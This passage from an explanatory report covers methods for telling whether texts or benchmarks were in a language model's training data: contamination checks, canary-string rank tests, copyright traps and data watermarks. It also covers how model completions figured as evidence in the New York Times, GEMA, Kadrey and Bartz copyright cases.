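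OpenAI didn't report running the same procedure on fixes made after the models' training, which would have shown how often GPT-5 could get a correct fix from a model that hadn't been trained on it. It did run its pipeline on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where signs of contamination were much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. This makes it less likely that the procedure alone explains the results, although SWE-bench Pro's fixes are generally longer and so harder to reproduce in full.

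*E2E-SWE* (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild public software projects from a specification and measured the share of 12-token runs in the new code that also occurred in the original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on at least 24 tasks, but eight other models never did. Those eight serve as a rough control, because they should have matched the original too if the specification had forced the wording of the code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which developers haven't yet trained to hold a conversation, reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. It also cites signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden grading rules, which are harder to guess than the end of a question because the task instructions don't mention them.

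### What a recited question means for the score

Many benchmark questions are older than the benchmark because its makers took them from competitions, textbooks, exam sites or code repositories. A model may have learned a question from one of these sources without training on the benchmark's files, so an accusation that the developer copied those files may be false. But if the answer was on the same page as the question, the model's score on that item is still suspect. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. It could have learned this from the release notes, but the knowledge still gave it an unfair advantage.

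Reprinted questions can cause a different error, because papers and forum posts often quote a few as examples, and a tester who tries only those may conclude that the whole benchmark leaked. Choosing questions at random avoids this, but ten questions are too few to estimate how much of the benchmark leaked. If a model has memorized one of ten randomly chosen questions, it could plausibly have memorized between 0.3% and 45% of the benchmark.

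If a model can complete a benchmark question because the question follows a template, its benchmark score may still be sound. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant of the completion test that hides one wrong answer of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this much less often for newly written questions than for existing benchmarks, but the researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess. For instance, if the other options are 10, 20 and 30, a model can guess 40 without having memorized the question.

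In code, a small bug may have only one natural fix. Two programmers may independently fix a crash by adding the same check for a missing value, and a model that does so has shown the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Longer solutions are more informative. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with the reference code on refactoring and test-writing tasks and found that the agents had written their own code instead of reproducing the original. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination.

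A benchmark prompt sometimes contains the answer, which inflates the score even if the model never trained on the question. According to an earlier manual check cited in *Cross-Context Verification*, 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved a solution that was already in the bug report or its comments.

Benchmark makers can repair flawed tests more easily than leaked questions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks and stops models from looking up solutions during the test, but they may have memorized the public fixes, which predate the models. One remedy is to exclude suspicious tasks. *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and left the flagged ones out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores.

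### Planting one random string out of a thousand

An owner who plans ahead can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a random string, known as a canary, in a text before publishing it. The strings come with their own controls, because the owner could just as easily have planted any of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe a rank test that uses this fact. The editor of the Gazette could run it as follows:

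1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length and format.
2. Pick one at random, hide it in the flood article's web page, and keep the other 999 secret.
3. When a new model comes out, measure its loss on all 1,000 strings.
4. Rank the strings from lowest loss to highest, counting ties against the planted one.

If the developer trained the model without the page, and the string appears nowhere else in the data, the model's ranking is independent of the editor's random choice. The chance that the editor planted the top-ranked string is then 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the model assigns much higher probability to some strings, such as those with repeated letters, because the editor was equally likely to plant any of them. In general, the chance that the planted string ranks among the top k of N is at most k/N, so counting a place in the top ten as evidence of training would give a false-positive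 rate of 1%.

Suppose a model trained on the page would rank the planted string first among 1,000 possible strings 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a first place is then at least 300, which raises the probability that the model trained on the page from 1% to about 75%, or from 50% to 99.7%. A larger set of possible strings gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each news article, which allows a billion alternatives. The editor also has to count attempts, since testing 20 models with 1,000 possible strings has up to a 2% chance of producing a false alarm.

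The planted string can identify the source, unlike the flood article's wording, because the Gazette's partners received the article without the string. If a developer used only the reprints, the string should rank no better than chance. The editor could also give each partner a different string to find out which versions the developer used.

This works only while the string stays where the editor put it. If another site copies the Gazette's page with its hidden code, a model trained on that copy may rank the string first. The result would still show that the text originally came from the Gazette's page, but not that the developer's crawler had visited that page or ignored a block. If a blogger finds the string and prints it in a post, a model could learn it without being trained on any of the article. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that the string carry no useful information and be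 unlikely to interest human readers.

### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary is a 32-digit hexadecimal string in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks released in 2022. It was meant to help developers find and remove those files before training, but it also works as a completion test because a model has practically no chance of guessing it. The string has spread far beyond the files it was meant to mark.

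According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B can all reproduce the canary string. The tester first tried Llama on Meta's own chat site, but the model there found the string by searching the web, so the tester had to switch to another site.

These recitals prove that each model's training data contained the string, but not that the data contained BIG-bench questions. Other benchmarks included the same string in their own markers so that filters would catch their files as well, and people also paste it into blog posts about AI evaluations. OpenAI separately acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data. There is no such confirmation for most of the other models.

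*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google chooses not to filter training data by the marker string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* explains that Google searches for the contents of the benchmarks instead. A page that mentions the string but contains no questions would pass this filter, so Gemini could learn the string even if the filter had removed every question.

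The blog post argues that this method is weaker, because it may miss discussions of individual questions and benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also catches copies of questions that lack the string. Both agree that using the two methods together would be better. Copies without the string also matter to testers, because a model that can't recite the string may still have seen the questions.

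### Copyright traps and data watermarks

Long before language models existed, mapmakers added fictitious streets and dictionary editors invented names to detect copying. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They gave each of 7,500 public-domain books its own trap, a passage repeated at random places in the book. They then tested whether the model's loss could be used to distinguish these traps from similar passages they had left out of the training data.

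| Length of trap | AUC with 100 copies | AUC with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Without traps, existing membership tests did little better than guessing on the books (0.51 and 0.52). Even the best trap is far from proof for a single book. An AUC of 0.75 means that a planted passage scores as more familiar to the model than an unplanted one three times out of four, so it would seldom rank first among 1,000. Unusual wording raised the score of the longest and most repeated traps from about 0.65 to about 0.8. Few novelists would accept 1,000 copies of an oddly worded paragraph in a book, but a news site can hide text from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a crawler also used by Common Crawl collected it.

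A publisher with many pages can instead spread one string across all of them. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) calls this a data watermark and compares the model's loss on the planted string with its loss on other random strings. The paper tests the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes, which are random-looking codes that computers calculate from files and that people often paste into StackExchange posts. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times in BLOOM's training data, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Some 128-character hashes that occurred only 12 times had a loss more than 10 standard deviations below the average for random strings. Two hashes that occurred many times in a single document were hard to detect, so the Gazette would do better to put its string on 200 pages than to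 repeat it 200 times on one.

Both methods depend on repetition, which developers try to remove. Most deduplication compares whole documents, so it would keep 200 different articles that all contained the same string. But it could discard the Gazette's flood page, along with its string, as a near-duplicate of a reprint. A developer who also removes repeated passages is more likely to remove the strings, although the cleaning rule that Ettinger and colleagues used applies only to strings of 500 bytes or more, and a 100-token trap is usually a little shorter.

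Shilov and colleagues propose varying each copy of a trap slightly, so that a search for exact repeats misses the copies. By their measurements, an owner who replaced 10 tokens in each copy of a 100-token trap would need about 1,600 copies to match the effect of 1,000 exact ones. They acknowledge that a developer who looks specifically for such traps could still remove them.

Other watermarks change the text itself. Wei and colleagues also replaced letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, which changes the tokens but not what a reader sees. When several owners used this method in the same training data, their watermarks weakened one another, while random strings hardly interfered. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with rarer synonyms and reports better detection than earlier methods. If the Gazette did this to the flood article, faithful reprints would carry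 the watermark too, so detecting it wouldn't identify the source.

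## Completions as evidence in copyright cases

Authors and publishers rarely hide random strings in their work before a dispute begins, so in court they usually have to rely on the text a model reproduces. If the developer admits to training on a work, the owner doesn't need a completion to prove it, but may still use one to argue that the model contains a copy or that users can get the text without paying.

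### The examples in *The New York Times* complaint

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J to its complaint listed 100 articles that GPT-4 had continued word for word for long stretches in completion tests, with the first part of each article as the prefix. The complaint also described ordinary requests to ChatGPT. In one, a user who claimed to be stuck behind the paywall asked for the first paragraph of "Snow Fall", a Pulitzer-winning article from 2012, and ChatGPT provided it.

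OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post, *OpenAI and journalism*. It said that the reproduced articles were years old and had spread across many third-party websites, and that the Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts. In a motion the next month, OpenAI added that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. It still calls the results "forced regurgitation" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

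The examples still have value as evidence of training even though the prompts contained excerpts. Every completion test supplies a prefix, and the first half of a news story seldom determines the wording of the second. Tens of thousands of attempts can't explain long matches either, since even a million random samples would almost never reproduce an unpredictable 25-token suffix by luck. But without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can tell how typical the hundred articles are. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let it question the consultant who worked on it.

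The point about third-party sites weakens the claim that GPT-4 learned the articles from the Times's own website. It does little to rebut the claim that the articles were in the training data, because copies on other sites can explain verbatim output only if OpenAI trained on some of them.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed. He wrote that the examples, together with reports of copying by users, "give rise to a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so Stein didn't test the examples.

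The publishers have since obtained more direct evidence. The court ordered OpenAI to set up a "sandbox", a controlled room with laptops on which the publishers could search the training data. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the Times and the other news publishers now claim infringement of more than 10.8 million works, and that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found 6.3 million of these in the training data. A completion adds little to the proof of training for those works. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million.

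### What 24 copies in 20 million chats measures

In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision on the central questions without a trial. OpenAI's case rests partly on how rarely ChatGPT recites the publishers' articles. The table lists the tests that OpenAI describes in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

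| Test | Run by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real user chats | OpenAI's expert | 20 million chats | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| Prompts about 710 random works | OpenAI's expert | over 68,000 outputs | no copies |
| Prompts designed to extract 19 random works | OpenAI's expert | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Prompts designed to extract the publishers' works | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | over 250 million prompts | parts of under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

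OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief on October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates in user chats, from 0.00011% for the Times and Daily News down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest matches OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

The figure of 24 estimates how often users receive copied text, and it is nearly useless for deciding whether the text was in the training data. If a model had memorized every article in the Harbour Gazette but no user ever asked about the town it covers, a search of 20 million chats would find no copies, just as if the developer had never collected the newspaper. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for old articles, which lowers the rate without removing anything from the training data.

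The rate also depends on which chats are counted in the total. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the news. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled chats, or 200 to 1,200 chats, would contain relevant material. If the 24 copies are among them, between 2% and 12% of the relevant chats contained a verbatim copy. The low overall rate still reasonably supports the argument that few readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper, which matters for fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

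The publishers dispute the sample itself. In a July motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of replacing millions of the logs they had requested. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI says it was defending the privacy of its users, including those who had deleted their chats.

Tests with extraction prompts address the question of training more directly, and they show how much a completion test can miss. If the share of works that the publishers' experts found in the training data, about 58%, also holds for the three publishers that ran these tests, then 250 million prompts recovered part of at most one in 22 of the works OpenAI had trained on. Even this small percentage could represent many articles. The Times alone asserts about 6 million, and 2.6% of those would be roughly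 157,000.

In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for the judge to rule, and a trial may follow (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on November 11, 2025. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), is the most detailed judicial treatment so far of what it proves when a model recites a text.

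Neither side disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the judges didn't have to infer membership. They asked whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the songs, and they reasoned in four steps:

1. Research has established that models can memorize training text and that users can extract it.
2. If the training data are known, a comparison with the output is enough to prove memorization, provided that the prompts are simple and the text is long enough.
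3. GEMA's lawyers had asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" with web search switched off, and the lyrics in the answers were clearly recognisable.
4. The lyrics were too long and complex for chance to have produced them. Here the judges cited *The Files are in the Computer*, whose test is that the probability of a near-exact copy must be "high enough to rule out coincidence".

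OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as "experts in song lyrics". To show that prompts can produce lyrics, it submitted a riddle with thirteen parts. The clues included another word for "without breath", the product of 6 and 6, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"). Strung together, the answers made two lines each from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering it takes to get lyrics out of a model that hasn't memorized them. A question that contains only a song's title supplies far less of the answer than the riddle did, and less than the 50-token prefix of a normal completion test.

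The judges' reasoning is sound for a complete song, but it is less careful than the research it relies on. They didn't estimate how predictable the lyrics were, and their reasoning mentions no test on songs the models couldn't have seen. GEMA could have asked the models the same questions about songs released after their training. OpenAI also pointed out that nearly all the outputs contained errors and that those for "36 Grad" and "Männer" were only fragments, for which chance and ordinary prediction are harder to rule out.

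The judges added that if the training data are secret, experts can look for memorization by measuring the model's confidence in its output. That method would need a comparison model, because GPT-2 was also highly confident about text that was merely predictable.

The judges didn't treat duplicates of the lyrics as an objection to GEMA's claim. They noted that a text is more likely to be memorized if it appears on many websites, and it didn't matter for the claim which of these sites OpenAI had used. After finding that the models had memorized the lyrics, the judges held that the models themselves contained reproductions under German copyright law. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

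### Fifty words in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. Meta didn't deny using the books, so here too completions weren't needed to prove it. The plaintiffs instead argued that Llama harmed their sales because it could reproduce parts of their work. The judge rejected this because even prompts designed to extract training data had not made any Llama model produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books.

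Fifty words and punctuation marks is about the length of the suffix in a standard completion test. Reproducing that much text was too little to hurt sales, but it would have been strong evidence of training if the passage was hard to predict and training had been in dispute.

The ruling also shows that a failed completion does not prove a book was absent from the training data. Llama was trained on Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, yet almost none of it can be extracted, so an outsider who relied on completions would have concluded that Meta had not used it. The 50-word limit does not apply to books outside the case, such as the first *Harry Potter* novel.

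### When it matters where the copy came from

Copyright protects a work's wording wherever it appears. A developer that copies the flood article from a reprint has still copied the Gazette's article, and in the United States not knowing who owned the text is no defence. The spread of the Times's articles to other sites therefore doesn't help OpenAI much against a copyright claim.

The objection is much stronger when the legal claim is about how the developer got the text. According to PayAuthors' summary of its October brief, OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter the publishers' own domains out of its data, didn't bypass paywalls, and didn't fine-tune GPT-3 on an archive of Times articles prepared for researchers. No completion can disprove any of these statements. For example, GPT-4 would recite a widely reprinted article whether or not the blocklist had worked.

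The publishers also accuse OpenAI of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of information such as an author's name or a copyright notice. If a reprint had already dropped the byline, a developer that copied the reprint didn't remove it. Similarly, if the Gazette had allowed one partner paper to license its reprints to AI developers, a model trained lawfully on that partner's archive would complete the flood article just as well as one trained on an unlicensed copy.

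In Munich, the parties disagreed about where the lyrics came from, and the outputs didn't settle the question. OpenAI said that it had collected all nine lyrics from pages that didn't block crawlers, while GEMA said that most of those pages carried a notice reserving the rights. The dispute mattered because German law permits copying for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. The judges held that this exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those that remain in the model, so it didn't cover the memorized lyrics even if the owners hadn't opted out.

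The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case from June 2025, depended on how Anthropic got its copies of the books. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. A model would recite a novel in the same way after training on either kind of copy. The evidence about piracy came from Anthropic, which a court can compel to disclose its records.

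Copyright owners are at a disadvantage when a developer objects that its model may have learned a text from a duplicate, because the developer knows the source and they don't. OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody could reasonably expect it to name every page from which it had taken the lyrics. In New York, the publishers accuse the company of hiding for two years that it could search its own training data. An owner without access to the training records can at least use a completion to justify a request for them.

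### When a model contains a copy

Lawyers disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work. If it is, each further copy of the model, including every download of an open-weight one, could infringe. American courts have not decided the question. In 2025, an English court held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

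The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper propose a practical test in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, which a Berkeley law journal published in November 2026. American law defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

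On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, because a short prompt yields the book every time. It contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any legal sense, as far as anyone can tell with current methods. The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 matches a book, the other 999 were not in the model beforehand, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that the matching one was. They compare the model to a word processor, which can produce any novel if somebody types it but doesn't contain every novel.

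They also raise the strongest objection to their own argument. A model might give a memorized passage a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each alternative a probability of 1 in 100 million. A search program that looks for the most probable continuation could then return the passage every time. Whether the model contains a copy would depend on the tester's software, which is an odd basis for liability. The Munich judges avoided this problem by requiring only that the model can generate a recognisable version of the text.

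Under either rule, some false positives would do little harm because copyright law would exclude them. Lemley and Cooper point out that models often memorize only a book's copyright notice, which doesn't infringe copyright. The same goes for a quotation that the book's author didn't write. The count of 24 copies could also matter. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy that users can't practically extract from a commercial chatbot might be too trivial for liability, although no court has yet faced such a case.

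### Standards of proof and error rates

Researchers usually require a false-positive rate of 1% or less before they call a text memorized. In an American civil case, by contrast, the copyright owner has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A German judge has to be convinced of the facts firmly enough to put doubts aside, even if error remains possible.

A court needs a starting probability to turn a false-positive rate into a probability of this kind. In the comparison on Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 completed 50-token suffixes 37 times as often when it had trained on them. Such a match raises the probability of a claim above 50% only if it was already above 1 in 38, or about 2.6%. If a publisher's experts had found 58% of its articles in the training data, the same match would raise the probability for a further article to about 98%, assuming it was as likely as the others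 to be there. With a statistical test that flags 3.8% of documents used in training and 1% of the rest, the starting probability would have to be about 21% for a positive result to raise it to 50%. Despite its low false-positive rate, such a test would seldom decide a case on its own.

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence may consider the method's known or potential error rate. An expert who relies on completions could estimate that rate with a test on matched controls, although the test would not address the paywall.

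The number of works also matters, because American law sets statutory damages for each work infringed. Suppose none of the 4.5 million articles missing from the publishers' findings had been in the training data, and the publishers ran one 50-token test on each. If the false-positive rate were 1 in 5,000, which is about the lowest rate that 5,000 controls can establish, the model would complete about 900 of them. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the publishers could claim $675,000 for articles that OpenAI never used.
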